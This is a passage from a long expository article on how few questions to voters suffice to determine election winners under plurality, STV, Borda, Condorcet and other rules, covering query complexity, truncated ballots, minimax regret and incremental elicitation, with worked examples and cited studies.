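In each case the two extra voters disagree about every pair, so they cancel out in the pairwise totals. In all three electorates, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by 3 to 2. STV elects C in the first, A in the second and B in the third, with no ties at any stage. Answers to pairwise questions show who would win each possible final round, but not which two candidates would reach it.

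For more candidates, Halpern and colleagues arrange them in a circle. Most voters rank last the candidate who follows their first choice around the circle, and every such ranking is equally common, so these voters give each candidate the same number of first places. The remaining voters, a fraction of 1/m², follow a version of the parity construction that gives one chosen candidate slightly fewer first places than the rest, so STV eliminates that candidate first. Nearly all of the eliminated candidate's supporters rank the next candidate around the circle last, so that candidate gains almost nothing from the transfer and is eliminated next. The eliminations continue around the circle until only the candidate just before the starting point is left. Changing which candidate the small group disadvantages can therefore make any candidate the winner, and no question about m−1 candidates reveals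 the change.

De Panafieu and colleagues use a similar chain reaction in their proof about how many bits STV needs. In their hard elections, changing one ballot can change who is eliminated, after which every transfer goes to the same candidate. STV is difficult under both measures partly because a tiny difference in an early round can change the winner.

Subset queries are insufficient only in the early rounds. Once only t candidates remain, one query about them returns their exact first-place shares, as it does in every later round. An organiser who knew which t candidates would remain could therefore finish the count with subset queries. These candidates may be easy to guess in elections with a few strong candidates and many hopeless ones, but the theorem implies that subset queries cannot identify them with certainty in every election.

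### How much can stay hidden

The theorem guarantees that any given method fails on some elections, but many others can still be decided from subsets. In the ten-voter election from the first section, A beats both B and C by 6 to 4, and B beats C by 9 to 1. B can come first only for the four voters who prefer it to A, and C only for the one voter who prefers it to B. A therefore has at least five first places, so pairwise comparisons are enough to identify the plurality winner. The same reasoning works whenever one candidate is far enough ahead.

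The lead a plurality winner needs to be identifiable depends greatly on t. With sets of m−1 candidates, a small lead is enough. Voters can be sorted into 2^(m−1) groups according to which rivals of A they rank below A. Suppose two electorates give the same answers to every question about m−1 candidates, but A's first-place share is larger by d in one of them. Then every group's share must also differ by d, and the direction depends on whether the number of rivals its voters rank below A is even or odd. Half the groups are therefore larger by d in one electorate, and since each of them must hold at least d of the voters there, d can't exceed 1/2^(m−2). With ten candidates that is 0.4 percentage points. The winner's share and a rival's share can each differ by that much, so a plurality winner who leads by more than 0.8 points is always identifiable from sets of nine.

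This reassurance doesn't extend to other rules. Suppose an organiser wants to know how often each of ten candidates is in a voter's top five. In the parity construction, exactly four candidates rank above A and B on 27% of the ballots, so A is fifth and B is sixth. On all the other ballots, A and B are either both in the top five or both outside it. A is therefore in the top five 27 percentage points more often than B, but the organiser cannot find out which of them is there more often by asking voters about nine candidates at a time.

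It also does not extend to small sets, which are the ones people can actually rank. Suppose there are a thousand candidates and voters are asked only to compare pairs. Half the voters put A first and half put A last, and all of them rank the other candidates in random order. Every pair then ties, just as it would if everyone had voted at random, even though A has 50% of the first places and each other candidate has 0.05%.

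Larger sets reduce this ambiguity slowly. To prove that every increase in subset size reveals something new, Ouaguenouni and colleagues fix how often one candidate takes each place and rank the others at random. Questions about three candidates can fail badly with electorates of this kind. Suppose there are 101 candidates, and 25.4% of voters rank A first while the rest rank A 68th. A's place then has a mean of 51 and a variance of 850, the same as a place drawn at random. Answers about sets of three depend only on those two numbers, so all six orders of any three candidates are equally common, even though A has a quarter of the first places and nobody else has even 1%. With sets of five and a very large number of candidates, a similar electorate can still hide a candidate with about a ninth of the first places.

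These electorates are artificial because the voters have strong views on A and none in common about anyone else, but candidates who are loved by one camp and disliked by another are common in real politics. Ouaguenouni and colleagues looked at council elections in Glasgow, state elections in New South Wales and a survey on the 2017 French presidential election, and found a few candidates whose rankings cluster at two separate levels. They could use only voters who had ranked every candidate, which in the French survey meant ranking 22 people, so their samples probably over-represent the politically engaged. The finding still suggests that pairwise data could miss something about a divisive candidate in a real election. Their plots don't show how often this would change the winner.

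Answers about subsets leave out much of the information in a profile. For ten candidates, a profile consists of 3,628,800 shares, one for each ranking. *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings* (Sibony, Clémençon and Jakubowicz, 2016) divides this information according to the smallest subset that reveals it. The part that appears only when people rank all m candidates has as many dimensions as there are ways to rearrange m objects so that none stays in its place. For ten candidates that is 1,334,961, or about 37% of the total. Exact answers about every set of five fix only 13,264 dimensions, or 0.4%, and answers about every pair fix 46. Most of the missing information makes no difference to any particular rule, and the Borda count uses none of it.

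The theorem concerns exact winners, but an organiser may also be content with a candidate who is nearly the best, and finding one can be a very different problem. The harmonic rule from the previous section cannot be computed from sets of any size t below m, so its worst-case guarantee is also 1/m, even though sets of twenty approximate it very closely with 50 candidates.

### Assumptions that fill the gap

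If people's preferences have a known structure, answers about small sets of candidates may determine everything else. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove this for two common models, under which answers about pairs are enough to calculate first places.

In the Plackett–Luce model, each candidate has a positive strength, and the probability that a voter picks a candidate first from a set is its strength divided by the total strength of that set. If 60% of voters prefer B to A, B is 1.5 times as strong as A. An organiser can multiply such ratios to find every candidate's relative strength, and therefore its share of first places among all m candidates.

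The other model places the candidates along a line, such as from left to right. Voters are single-peaked if each has a favourite position on the line and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. A voter's favourite is then the candidate they prefer to each neighbour. If the order is A, B, C, voters who prefer A to B have A as their favourite, those who prefer C to B have C, and the rest have B. The organiser has to know the order of the candidates, which Ouaguenouni and colleagues say is rarely the case in practice.

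These models give different results for the two groups of ten voters near the start of this section. In both groups, B beats each rival by 60% to 40%, and A and C tie. Plackett–Luce assigns strengths of 1, 1.5 and 1 to A, B and C, which gives B 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, of first places. The single-peaked model gives B 20%. B's true share is 20% in the first group and 60% in the second, so the single-peaked model is right about the first group and both models are wrong about the second. The pairwise answers are consistent with either model, so the organiser cannot tell from them that a model is wrong. A question about all three candidates would expose the error. With more candidates, questions about sets of three are still enough to check the single-peaked model, because voters are single-peaked along a given line exactly when nobody ranks the middle candidate of any three last. Plackett–Luce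 is harder to check, because in the m electorates of the parity construction, every question that leaves out a candidate gets the same answers as it would from a Plackett–Luce population with equal strengths. Only a question about all m candidates can expose the error there.

Plackett–Luce also makes the choice of voting rule unimportant, because under this model the strongest candidate wins the plurality vote, the Borda count and every head-to-head contest. An organiser who adopts it excludes by assumption the cases in which plurality and the Borda count disagree, which are the cases where choosing plurality matters.

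Changing the goal can also help. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) models a voter's utility as a weighted sum of a candidate's numerical features, with weights that differ between voters. Under this model, one pairwise comparison per voter is enough to select the candidate with the highest total utility. This doesn't contradict the impossibility, because total utility is a different target from plurality and the linear model excludes many profiles.

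### Keeping one person's answers together

The idealised model returns the shares for each question separately, with no record of which person gave which answer. This restriction matters because pairwise comparisons can reveal a voter's favourite if the organiser keeps that voter's answers together. The voter compares two candidates, then compares the preferred one with a third, and so on. After m−1 comparisons, the remaining candidate is the voter's favourite among all m. Ouaguenouni and colleagues call this a chain, and show that no pairwise procedure can identify a favourite in fewer than m−1 comparisons.

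Plurality requires some people to consider every candidate, however few appear on each screen. A chain of pairwise comparisons spreads that work over many screens, but with a thousand comments, each of those people still has to make 999 comparisons.

Trying to get extra data from chains can also produce misleading results. Suppose half the voters rank three candidates A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A, so that A and C tie. Each voter completes a chain in random order. If the organiser also counts comparisons that follow logically from the answers, C appears to win only a quarter of its contests with A. Voters whose favourite is A always reveal that they prefer A to C, but voters whose favourite is B reveal a preference between A and C only when the chain compares the two directly, which happens in a third of the possible orders. Combining answers from many people therefore requires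 attention to which voters had the chance to reveal each preference.

An easier way around the theorem is to have a small random sample of voters consider all the candidates. If a thousand people each name their favourite, the organiser can estimate any one candidate's share of first places to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence. This is practical with twenty candidates, but few people would read thousands of comments. With that many, even the leader might have only 1% of the first places, and a sample of this size couldn't reliably distinguish it from its closest rivals.

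The theorem also does not cover questions that let the voter, rather than the organiser, decide which candidates to report on. If a ballot has room for three names out of sixteen, the voter chooses those three from the whole field, so the first name is a complete plurality vote even though the ballot looks like a ranking of a small subset. Asking voters whether they prefer any other candidate to a suggested one has a similar effect, since a voter who answers no has named a favourite.

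## How many comparisons it takes to find a Condorcet winner or a Borda winner

Answers about pairs of candidates determine the Borda and Condorcet winners, but they can't always reveal the plurality or STV winner. In the idealised model, only the number of queries matters. Asking about every pair of m candidates takes m(m−1)/2 queries, which is 120 for 16 candidates. Fewer than 2m queries are enough to find the Condorcet winner, but finding the Borda winner can require asking about every pair.

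### A knockout followed by a check

Procaccia (2008), in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem*, gave a method with two phases:

1. Hold a knockout tournament, in which the candidate that the majority prefers in each pair goes through to the next round.
2. Compare the survivor with every candidate it hasn't met. If it wins all of these contests, it is the Condorcet winner. Otherwise there is none.

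A Condorcet winner never loses a contest, so if one exists, it survives the knockout. The check is necessary because one candidate always survives, even when every candidate would lose to another.

With 16 candidates, each query in the knockout removes one candidate, so the first phase takes 15 queries. The survivor has then beaten four opponents and must still be compared with the other 11, for a total of 26 queries. In general, the knockout takes m−1 queries. In a balanced bracket, the survivor has met at least ⌊log₂ m⌋ opponents (where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down), so the total is at most 2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2. For a thousand candidates, that is 1,989 queries, or 0.4% of all pairs.

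A balanced bracket saves a few queries. If the organiser compared one leader with each challenger in turn, the last challenger could win after a single contest, leaving 14 others to check, for a total of 29 queries. An organiser who knows that a Condorcet winner exists can skip the check and stop after m−1 queries.

Dey (2016) notes in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* that Balasubramanian, Raman and Srinivasaragavan had published the same bound in 1997. No method can improve on it in the worst case, because an opponent who makes up the answers as the questions arrive can force the organiser to ask that many. The opponent gives each candidate one token. When two unbeaten candidates meet, the one with fewer tokens wins and takes the other's tokens. When an unbeaten candidate meets one that has already lost, the unbeaten one loses and its tokens are discarded. Each answer removes at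 most one unbeaten candidate, so the organiser needs at least m−1 queries to get down to one. That candidate's tokens have at least doubled with each win, and there were only m tokens at the start, so it has won at most ⌊log₂ m⌋ times. The organiser must still compare it with every candidate it has not yet met, because a single defeat would mean there is no Condorcet winner.

Some set of voters could always produce the opponent's answers. For each pair, take two voters who both rank the intended winner just above the intended loser. One puts the pair at the top and the other puts it at the bottom, and they rank the remaining candidates in opposite orders, so their votes cancel out on every other pair. Combining the voters for all pairs gives any desired set of results with the same narrow margin in each, so the organiser learns only who won each comparison, even from the exact vote shares.

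### When there is no Condorcet winner

If the survivor fails the check, the organiser has learned only that there is no Condorcet winner. Rules that always choose a winner from the majority results need far more queries. The Copeland rule, for example, elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests. Suppose seven candidates stand in a circle and each beats the next three. Each has three wins, so all seven tie for first. Reversing any one result gives one candidate four wins, making it the only winner, so an organiser who has skipped one of the 21 pairs can't tell whether the seven tie. Dey used this construction to prove that finding all the Copeland winners can require every pair.

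*Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Arora and Kumar, 2026) surveys earlier results showing that finding just one Copeland winner still takes a number of queries that grows with m², even for methods that choose their questions at random. The same growth applies to finding the top cycle, the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside it.

Elections that come close to having a Condorcet winner need fewer queries. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only candidate in the top cycle. Dey showed that if the top cycle has at most some fixed number of candidates, the number of queries needed to find the top cycle or the Copeland winners grows only like m log m.

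### When each answer comes from one person

When the organiser has to estimate the shares from individual answers, a few close contests can account for most of the answers needed. Suppose there are a thousand candidates and the winner of every contest has at least 60% support. By Hoeffding's inequality, asking about 730 people per query is enough to get all 1,989 results right with probability 0.999, for a total of 1.4 million answers. A single contest at 51 to 49 would need about 73,000 people.

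Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, looked for ways to avoid such close contests, assuming that a Condorcet winner exists. The organiser can then identify A as the winner by showing either that A beats every other candidate or that every other candidate loses to someone. Suppose A beats B by 51 to 49, but C beats B by 80 to 20. C's share is thirty times as far from 50% as A's, so ruling out B by comparing it with C takes about one nine-hundredth as many answers as comparing it with A.

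But the organiser first has to find C. If C is the only one of a thousand candidates who beats B clearly, the search may use as many comparisons as it saves. Saad and colleagues' method balances the comparisons spent on the search against those it saves, without knowing the margins in advance, and they proved that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The shortcut fails without the assumption, because B's defeat by C doesn't show whether A beats B.

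### Why the Borda count can require every pair

An organiser looking for a Condorcet winner can discard a candidate after one defeat. This doesn't work for the Borda count, because a candidate can make up for a defeat by doing well against others.

Suppose an organiser has asked voters about 119 of the 120 pairs among 16 candidates, leaving out only X against Y, and every pair tied. This could happen if half the voters rank Y first, X second and the other candidates below them in some order, while the other half rank those candidates in the reverse order, followed by Y and then X. Every voter then prefers Y to X, so Y is the Borda winner. Swapping X and Y on every ballot would make X the Borda winner without changing any of the 119 answers.

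Because all the answers were ties, choosing each question based on earlier answers did not help. Any pair the organiser leaves out could contain the difference that decides the winner. A deterministic method, which makes no random choices, must therefore ask about every pair in the worst case.

Many elections are easier than this. Suppose 90% of voters rank A first, 10% rank A last, and everyone ranks the other 15 candidates in random order. The organiser learns from 15 queries that A beats each rival by 90 to 10, which gives A 13.5 points per voter. The organiser then arranges the rivals in a circle and compares each with its two neighbours, using 15 more queries. Each rival now has 0.1 points from its contest with A, one point from its two ties, and at most 12 from its remaining contests. No rival can score more than 13.1, so A must be the Borda winner after 30 queries. With a thousand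 candidates and the same pattern of opinions, this method takes about 100,000 queries, or a fifth of all pairs.

### Covering numbers

Larger subsets reduce the number of queries, because each one settles several pairs at once. For a given scoring rule, let t* be the smallest subset size from which an organiser can compute it. For the Borda count t* is 2, and for the rule (9, 4, 1, 0) it is 3. The covering number cov(m, t, t*) is the smallest number of sets of t candidates that together contain every set of t* candidates. Each set of t contains C(t, t*) sets of t*, so

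cov(m, t, t*) ≥ C(m, t*) / C(t, t*).

Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, and a set of four shown to a voter contains 6 of them, so covering every pair takes at least 120/6 = 20 sets. Twenty are enough, because there is an arrangement in which each pair appears exactly once. This bound can't always be reached. With four candidates shown three at a time, the bound is 6/3 = 2, but any two sets of three miss a pair, so the covering number (the fewest sets that cover every pair) is 3.

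Halpern and colleagues proved that a deterministic method needs exactly cov(m, t, t*) queries in the worst case. That many are enough because their answers include the answer for every set of t* candidates. To show that fewer are not enough, they used the parity construction to hide the decisive difference in one set of t* candidates. Any query that leaves out at least one member of that set gets the same answers as if everyone had voted at random. If no query covers the whole set, any of its members could be the winner, so whichever candidate the organiser names could be wrong.

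Finding a Condorcet winner still takes far fewer queries than finding a Borda winner. With 16 candidates in sets of four, four queries leave at most one unbeaten candidate per set, and a fifth compares those that remain. Any candidate still unbeaten has then been compared with six others, and three more queries compare it with the other nine. The total is eight queries, while the Borda count needs 20. With a thousand candidates in sets of five, the Borda count needs at least 49,950 queries, and a rule with t* = 3 needs at least 16.6 million.

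### Choosing questions at random

An organiser who chooses questions at random might cover the decisive set by luck. Halpern and colleagues put a limit on how much this can help. If the organiser makes at most δ × C(m, t*)/C(t, t*) queries, these cover at most a fraction δ of the sets of t* candidates. In the worst case, the probability of naming the winner is then at most

min(δ + 1/m, δ + (1−δ)/t*).

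Suppose the opponent picks the decisive set at random, then picks the winner at random from its members. The queries cover that set with probability at most δ. If they don't, the organiser has to guess. A blind guess is right with probability 1/m, and adding this to δ gives the first bound. The second bound allows for the guess being in the decisive set, where it is still right with probability only 1/t*.

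With 16 candidates, asking about half of the 120 pairs finds the Borda winner with a probability of at most 56%. Reaching 90% takes at least 101 pairs, and reaching 99% takes at least 118. Choosing pairs at random therefore saves very few questions when the organiser wants to be nearly certain of the winner.

The true limits may be even lower than the formula's. With three candidates and pairwise queries, the formula limits the probability of success to 2/3 after one query and 5/6 after two. Halpern and colleagues found that the best guarantees are 1/3 and 1/2, so in the worst case one query is no better than guessing without asking anything.

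To succeed with probability 1/2 using two queries, the organiser picks a candidate at random and asks about both of its pairs, which reveals its Borda score. If the score is above the three candidates' average, the organiser elects that candidate. Otherwise the organiser elects one of the other two at random. In the ten-voter election from the first section, A has 12 points, B has 13 and C has 5, so the average is 10. If the organiser starts with B, the rule elects B, the Borda winner. Starting with A elects A, and starting with C leads to a random choice between A and B, so the organiser elects B with probability 1/2 overall.

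To prove that nothing does better, Halpern and colleagues constructed elections from the Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and so on), where each number is the sum of the previous two. Measured from the average, the three Borda scores are always consecutive Fibonacci numbers with the largest made negative, such as 5, 8 and −13. Suppose two queries show that a candidate is 8 units above the average. The other scores could be 5 and −13, in which case it wins, or 13 and −21, in which case it loses. If the candidate is instead 8 units below the average, the other scores are 5 and 3, but the organiser can't tell which candidate has which score. Either way, the best guess is right only slightly more than half the time, and this advantage shrinks towards zero as the list of possible elections grows.

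For fixed t and t*, the number of queries needed to beat a blind guess by a fixed amount grows like m to the power t*. The best success probability for a given number of queries was still unknown in general in 2024, and no later work appears to have determined it. The results that Arora and Kumar review don't answer this question because they concern rules that depend only on who wins each contest, whereas Borda scores also depend on the margins of victory.

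### Settling for nearly the best

These bounds apply to finding the exact winner, so they don't conflict with the random-pairs method, which only finds a candidate with nearly the highest Borda score. Suppose there are a thousand candidates and every pair is tied except one, in which every voter prefers Y to X. Y then wins 50.05% of its comparisons, X wins 49.95%, and every other candidate wins 50%. Detecting Y's lead from random pairs would take about 30 billion voters. Electing any other candidate lowers the winner's share of comparisons won by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so for most purposes finding the exact winner isn't worth the effort.

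How much work an organiser avoids by accepting a near-winner depends on how the work is measured. Service and Adams, in *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules*, counted the bits that voters must send. With n voters and m candidates, the number of bits needed to find the exact Borda winner grows like nm log m. Finding a candidate whose score is within a small fixed percentage of the best still requires a number that grows like nm, so accepting a near-winner reduces the bits by a factor of only about log m.

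## Naming only one's favourites: truncated ballots and questions that stop early

In the methods so far, the organiser decides which candidates each voter sees. With a truncated ballot, each voter considers all m candidates but ranks only their t favourites. San Francisco's three-name ballots worked this way, with t = 3 and m = 16.

These ballots reveal the plurality winner even with t = 1, which subset queries are bad at finding, but they make the Borda winner hard to find. Suppose the ten voters from the first section name only their favourites. B won their Borda count because B's four supporters put A last. If those four had put A second, A would have won, but the ballots would look the same.

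A truncated ballot contains a lot of information about pairs, because a voter prefers every candidate they name to every candidate they leave out. With 50 candidates and t = 5, it shows the voter's preference on 235 of the 1,225 pairs, 10 between two named candidates and 225 between a named and an unnamed one. A ranking of five random candidates covers only 10 pairs, but those are a fair sample of the voter's opinions. The 235 pairs all involve the voter's favourites and leave the order of the other 45 candidates unknown.

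### Choosing the candidate with the smallest regret

An organiser who wants the Borda winner but has only truncated ballots must assume something about the empty places. Lu and Boutilier's *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (2011) proposed assuming the worst case for each candidate. For any completion of the ballots, a candidate's regret is the winner's score minus the candidate's own. A candidate's maximum regret is its largest regret over all completions. The organiser elects the candidate with the smallest maximum regret, called the minimax regret choice.

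Under the Borda count there is no need to search through all the completions. To find the most by which a rival Y could beat X, the organiser can fill in each ballot separately:

- If the ballot names both, the difference between them is already fixed.
- If it names only X, Y goes in the first empty place.
- If it names only Y, X goes last.
- If it names neither, Y goes in the first empty place and X goes last.

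For the ten voters with t = 1, this gives the following results. A negative number means that the rival stays behind however the other places are filled.

| Candidate elected | Most A could lead by | Most B could lead by | Most C could lead by | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| B | 8 | – | 2 | 8 |
| C | 16 | 14 | – | 16 |

For example, the entry for B against A assumes that B is second on the six ballots that name A, so B trails by one point on each, and that A is last on the four ballots that name B, so B leads by two points on each. The organiser elects A. The true winner is B, but A's score is only one point lower, and the organiser knew in advance that the gap couldn't exceed two.

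The minimax regret choice can be a candidate who is certain to lose. In an example from Bentert and Skowron, five candidates compete under a rule that gives 3 points for first place, 1 for each of the next three and 0 for last. Four voters name two candidates each: B then A, C then A, D then A, and E then A. A has exactly 4 points however the ballots continue. The other four candidates share 20 points, so at least one of them has 5 or more. But any of those four might have only 3 points while another has 6, a regret of 3. A's regret is at most 2, so A is the minimax regret choice. Lu and Boutilier found a similar case and didn't consider it a flaw. That seems right if the score measures how good a candidate is for the group, but not if the organiser has promised to elect the Borda winner.

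When the maximum regret falls to zero, the chosen candidate at least ties for first place in every completion, and the questions can stop. Lu and Boutilier also used regret to decide whom to ask next. Their method finds the rival that could beat the current choice by the most, then questions the voter whose answer could most narrow that possible gap. They tested it with the Borda count on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 ballots from the 2002 election in the Dublin North constituency, which had twelve candidates. The table shows how many names per voter it took to prove who had won.

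| | Chosen by regret | Everyone's first choice, then everyone's second, and so on | Voters chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, 10 candidates | 3.40 | 4.18 | 5.50 |
| Dublin North, 12 candidates | 5.47 | 6.91 | 8.38 |

Choosing by regret therefore saves about a fifth of the questions compared with going round the voters in turn. The saving was larger with pairwise comparisons. Finding the sushi winner took 11.8 comparisons per voter, against 20.6 when comparisons were chosen at random and up to 25 when each voter's whole ranking was sorted. For Dublin North, about six comparisons per voter cut the maximum regret to 18% of its starting value, so an organiser who can tolerate a small error may stop much earlier. However, the Dublin figures come from an unusual group of voters, because Lu and Boutilier could use only the 8% of the constituency's 43,942 ballots that ranked all twelve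 candidates.

### What a few names can guarantee

If minimax regret is the most cautious way to read truncated ballots, how bad can its choice still be? Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang, in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, give an example with five voters who each name two of five candidates:

| Named | Left out, in the voter's true order |
|---|---|
| A, B | C, D, E |
| B, C | D, E, A |
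| C, D | B, E, A |
| D, E | B, C, A |
| E, A | B, C, D |

The organiser sees only the left column, in which every candidate has one first place and one second place. Nothing distinguishes them, so suppose the organiser elects A. In the full rankings, B beats every other candidate and is the Condorcet winner. Minimax scores each candidate by their worst head-to-head contest, in which B gets 3 votes out of 5 and A gets 1, because only one voter prefers A to E. Under the Borda count, B has 13 points and A has 7. Any other choice could be equally bad, because the right-hand column could be the same with the letters changed.

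In the same circle with m candidates and t names, A gets one vote in its worst contest and B gets at least m−t. Bentert and Skowron proved that no deterministic method can guarantee more than 1/(m−t) of the best Minimax score, and that a cautious method guarantees at least 1/(m−t/2). With 50 candidates and five names, both bounds are about 2%. The Copeland rule may have no such guarantee. Ayadi and colleagues constructed elections in which the candidate who does best on the named places loses every head-to-head contest.

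The Borda count does better. Its winner is guaranteed roughly t/m of the best score, which is 11% for five names out of 50. The case t = 1 shows why the guarantee is no higher. Suppose each candidate is the favourite of n/m voters. The elected candidate gets m−1 points from each of its own supporters and might be last for everyone else. A rival with just as many supporters might be second for everyone else, getting m−2 points from each, which makes its total m−1 times as high. Bentert and Skowron's guarantee is the best possible for any deterministic method, and Ayadi and colleagues showed that an organiser can achieve it just by giving unnamed candidates zero points.

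An 11% guarantee sounds dreadful, and in one sense it is worse than ignoring the ballots. The average candidate always has exactly half the maximum possible Borda score, so drawing the winner by lot gives at least half the best score on average. The guarantee is low because it covers a method that makes no random choices, in the single most unfavourable election. But it also doesn't improve as more people vote. With random pairs, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows, because the organiser is sampling from all the pairs. With truncated ballots, the lower places stay hidden however many people take part. (*Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences*, from 2022, judges truncated ballots by the voters' total utility instead, a measure that a later section explains.)

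### Top choices or random subsets?

Bentert and Skowron also compared the two kinds of ballot by simulation. They generated elections with 50 candidates and between 10 and 1,000 voters, and ran each setting 500 times. Voters ranked either their 2, 5 or 8 favourite candidates or a random set of the same size. The rankings came from three models. In the first, every ranking was equally likely. In the second, voters and candidates had random positions on a line, and voters preferred nearer candidates. The third mixed three Mallows models, each of which makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of candidates it orders differently from a reference ranking. In a Mallows model, a parameter φ sets how much voters disagree, from 0, where everyone holds the reference ranking, to 1, where every ranking is equally likely.

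For the Borda count, random subsets did clearly better on the line and in the Mallows mixture. Truncated ballots did better only when rankings were completely random. For Minimax, truncated ballots usually did better, which makes sense since each one settles many more pairs. But on the line they led to much worse winners than random subsets did.

The positions of voters and candidates on the line explain that failure. The Borda and Minimax winners are near the middle, where voters on both sides find them acceptable. But each voter names only the nearest candidates, so the number of mentions a candidate gets depends on how many others are nearby. A central candidate with close neighbours on both sides may get fewer mentions than one alone on the far left, and the ballots don't show that voters on the right would much prefer the central one.

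Bentert and Skowron conclude that random subsets are usually better, because real preferences usually have some structure. This is persuasive for the Borda count, but for Minimax it depends heavily on how often real electorates resemble the line. The simulations also compare ballots with the same number of ranked candidates, although naming the best five of 50 takes far more reading than ranking five assigned candidates. If the comparison held the amount of reading constant, random subsets would look even better.

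### When the hidden places decide the winner

Worst-case analyses and simulations do not settle how many candidates each voter must name in a typical election. *Efficient Vote Elicitation under Candidate Uncertainty* (Oren, Filmus and Boutilier, 2013) studies the smallest number of top choices per voter that identifies the plurality or Borda winner with high probability when some candidates may turn out to be unavailable. *Efficient Voting via The Top-k Elicitation Scheme* (Filmus and Oren, 2014) extends the analysis to all positional scoring rules.

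Suppose every ranking of the m candidates is equally likely. Each candidate's score has a visible part, from the ballots that name it, and a hidden part, from the rest. Filmus and Oren estimate the visible part by giving every unnamed candidate the average of the points left over. The candidate with the highest visible score is the true winner if its lead is larger than any advantage the hidden parts give its rivals. Let V and H be the variances of the visible and hidden parts on one ballot. Averaged over n voters, the gap between the top two visible scores is typically about √(V/(n log m)), where the log m appears because the top two of many random scores tend to be close together. The difference between the same two candidates' hidden parts is about √(H/n). Both shrink at the same rate as n grows, so the organiser needs V/H to be larger than about log m, regardless of the number of voters.

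The answer therefore depends on how much of the variance lies in the places that voters leave blank. For the Borda count, that share is about (1 − t/m)³, or 73% when voters name five of 50 candidates. For the harmonic rule (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), it is only 4% with the same ballots, because the points differ so little after the first few places.

Filmus and Oren proved that the Borda count needs the number of names t to grow at least in proportion to the number of candidates m, which improved on the 2013 paper's bound of m/log m. The Copeland rule needs at least about m/√(log m). A rule in which each place earns a fixed fraction of the points for the place above needs only about log log m names. The harmonic rule needs only about log m, even though no method can compute it exactly from subsets smaller than the full set of candidates. That figure depends on the rankings, however, and Filmus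 and Oren also constructed a distribution of preferences under which the harmonic rule needs t proportional to m, even if the organiser knows the distribution.

At the other extreme, suppose one candidate is more likely than any other to be in a voter's top one, top two, top three and so on. Every Mallows model with φ below 1 has such a candidate. With enough voters, this candidate wins under every positional scoring rule, and first choices alone identify it. Ayadi and colleagues measured what happens in between. They generated 1,000 elections for each setting, with seven candidates, and checked how often the truncated ballots gave the same winner as the full rankings. With 500 voters the success rates were:

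| Rule | One name, φ = 0.7 | One name, φ = 0.9 | One name, φ = 1 | Two names, φ = 0.9 | Two names, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 100% | 86% | 74% | 95% | 86% |
| Borda | 100% | 77% | 40% | 87% | 58% |
| STV | 100% | 76% | 47% | 85% | 59% |
| Copeland | 100% | 73% | 32% | 84% | 43% |

They also drew samples from the Dublin North ballots. When 50 voters each named three of the twelve candidates, the harmonic rule found its winner 92% of the time, STV 82% and the other rules about 75%. With samples of roughly 1,300 voters, one name per voter was enough to find the winner every time.

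Ayadi and colleagues take this as evidence that very short ballots work well in practice. It is good evidence that such ballots often identify the right winner, but with t = 1 all of these methods are the same as plurality. If ballots with one name always identify the Borda, Copeland and STV winners, then all of these rules elect the plurality winner in those elections, and the organiser gains nothing by choosing one of them over plurality. For an organiser who chooses the Borda count because it can elect a compromise candidate with few first places, the relevant test is how truncated ballots perform when such a candidate exists. The simulations on a line suggest that they perform badly.

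### Asking for one more name at a time

Fixing in advance the number t of favourites each voter names wastes effort in easy elections and may leave difficult ones undecided. The organiser can instead ask a voter for their favourite, later for their next favourite, and stop as soon as the winner is certain. Voters must stay available between questions, so this method suits a committee better than casual visitors to a website.

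Most rules still require nearly full rankings in the worst case, but the reason may be the election rather than the method. In the ten-voter election, 20 names reveal every ranking, and even someone who already knew them all would need 18 names to prove that B won the Borda count, so no method could save much. Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, therefore divide the number of names a method asks for by the smallest number that would have proved the result in hindsight. The largest value of this ratio over all elections is the method's competitive ratio. A low competitive ratio means that the method never asks for far more names than necessary, even if some elections require many.

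For plurality, the best possible ratio is 2, and the organiser achieves it by asking every voter for one name. Nobody can prove a plurality winner with fewer than n/2 names, since the voters who weren't asked would be a majority and might all share another favourite. No method can guarantee a lower ratio, because the answers may keep two candidates level until almost everyone has been asked, even though just over half the voters would have been enough if the organiser had known whom to ask. Among the ten voters, those were the six who support A.

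The k-approval rule gives one point to each of a voter's top k candidates. For k of at least 2, the best ratio is k, and asking everyone for k names again achieves it. Suppose nearly everyone puts A first and B in place k. An organiser who knew the ballots in advance could prove that A has won using one name from each of A's supporters and a few complete lists. An organiser who doesn't know them has to keep asking until place k, because B's few missing approvals could be on any ballot. Veto is k-approval with k = m−1, so its best ratio is m−1.

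### Pruning voters who have nothing left to add

For the Borda count, the obvious method is to collect everyone's first choice, then everyone's second, and so on until the winner is certain. Shah and Yu show that this can collect far more names than necessary. In an election with 50 candidates and 1,001 voters, for example, suppose 500 voters rank A first and B second, another 500 rank B first and A second, and the last voter ranks A 49th and B 50th. After two rounds A and B are tied, far ahead of everyone else, and only the last voter can separate them. But the method still collects a name from every voter in each round until round 49, for a total of 49,049 names, when in hindsight 2,049 would have been enough.

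Shah and Yu's repair, which they call LevelPruning, stops questioning people whose remaining answers cannot matter. Each round has four steps:

1. Ask every active voter for their next favourite.
2. Work out the lowest and highest total score each candidate could still have.
3. Rule out any candidate whose highest possible score is below another candidate's lowest.
4. Stop asking any voter who has already named every candidate still in contention.

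When no active voters remain, the candidates still in contention win. In the example, the second round leaves only A and B. A thousand voters have named both, so only the last voter has to continue, and the method finishes after 2,049 names.

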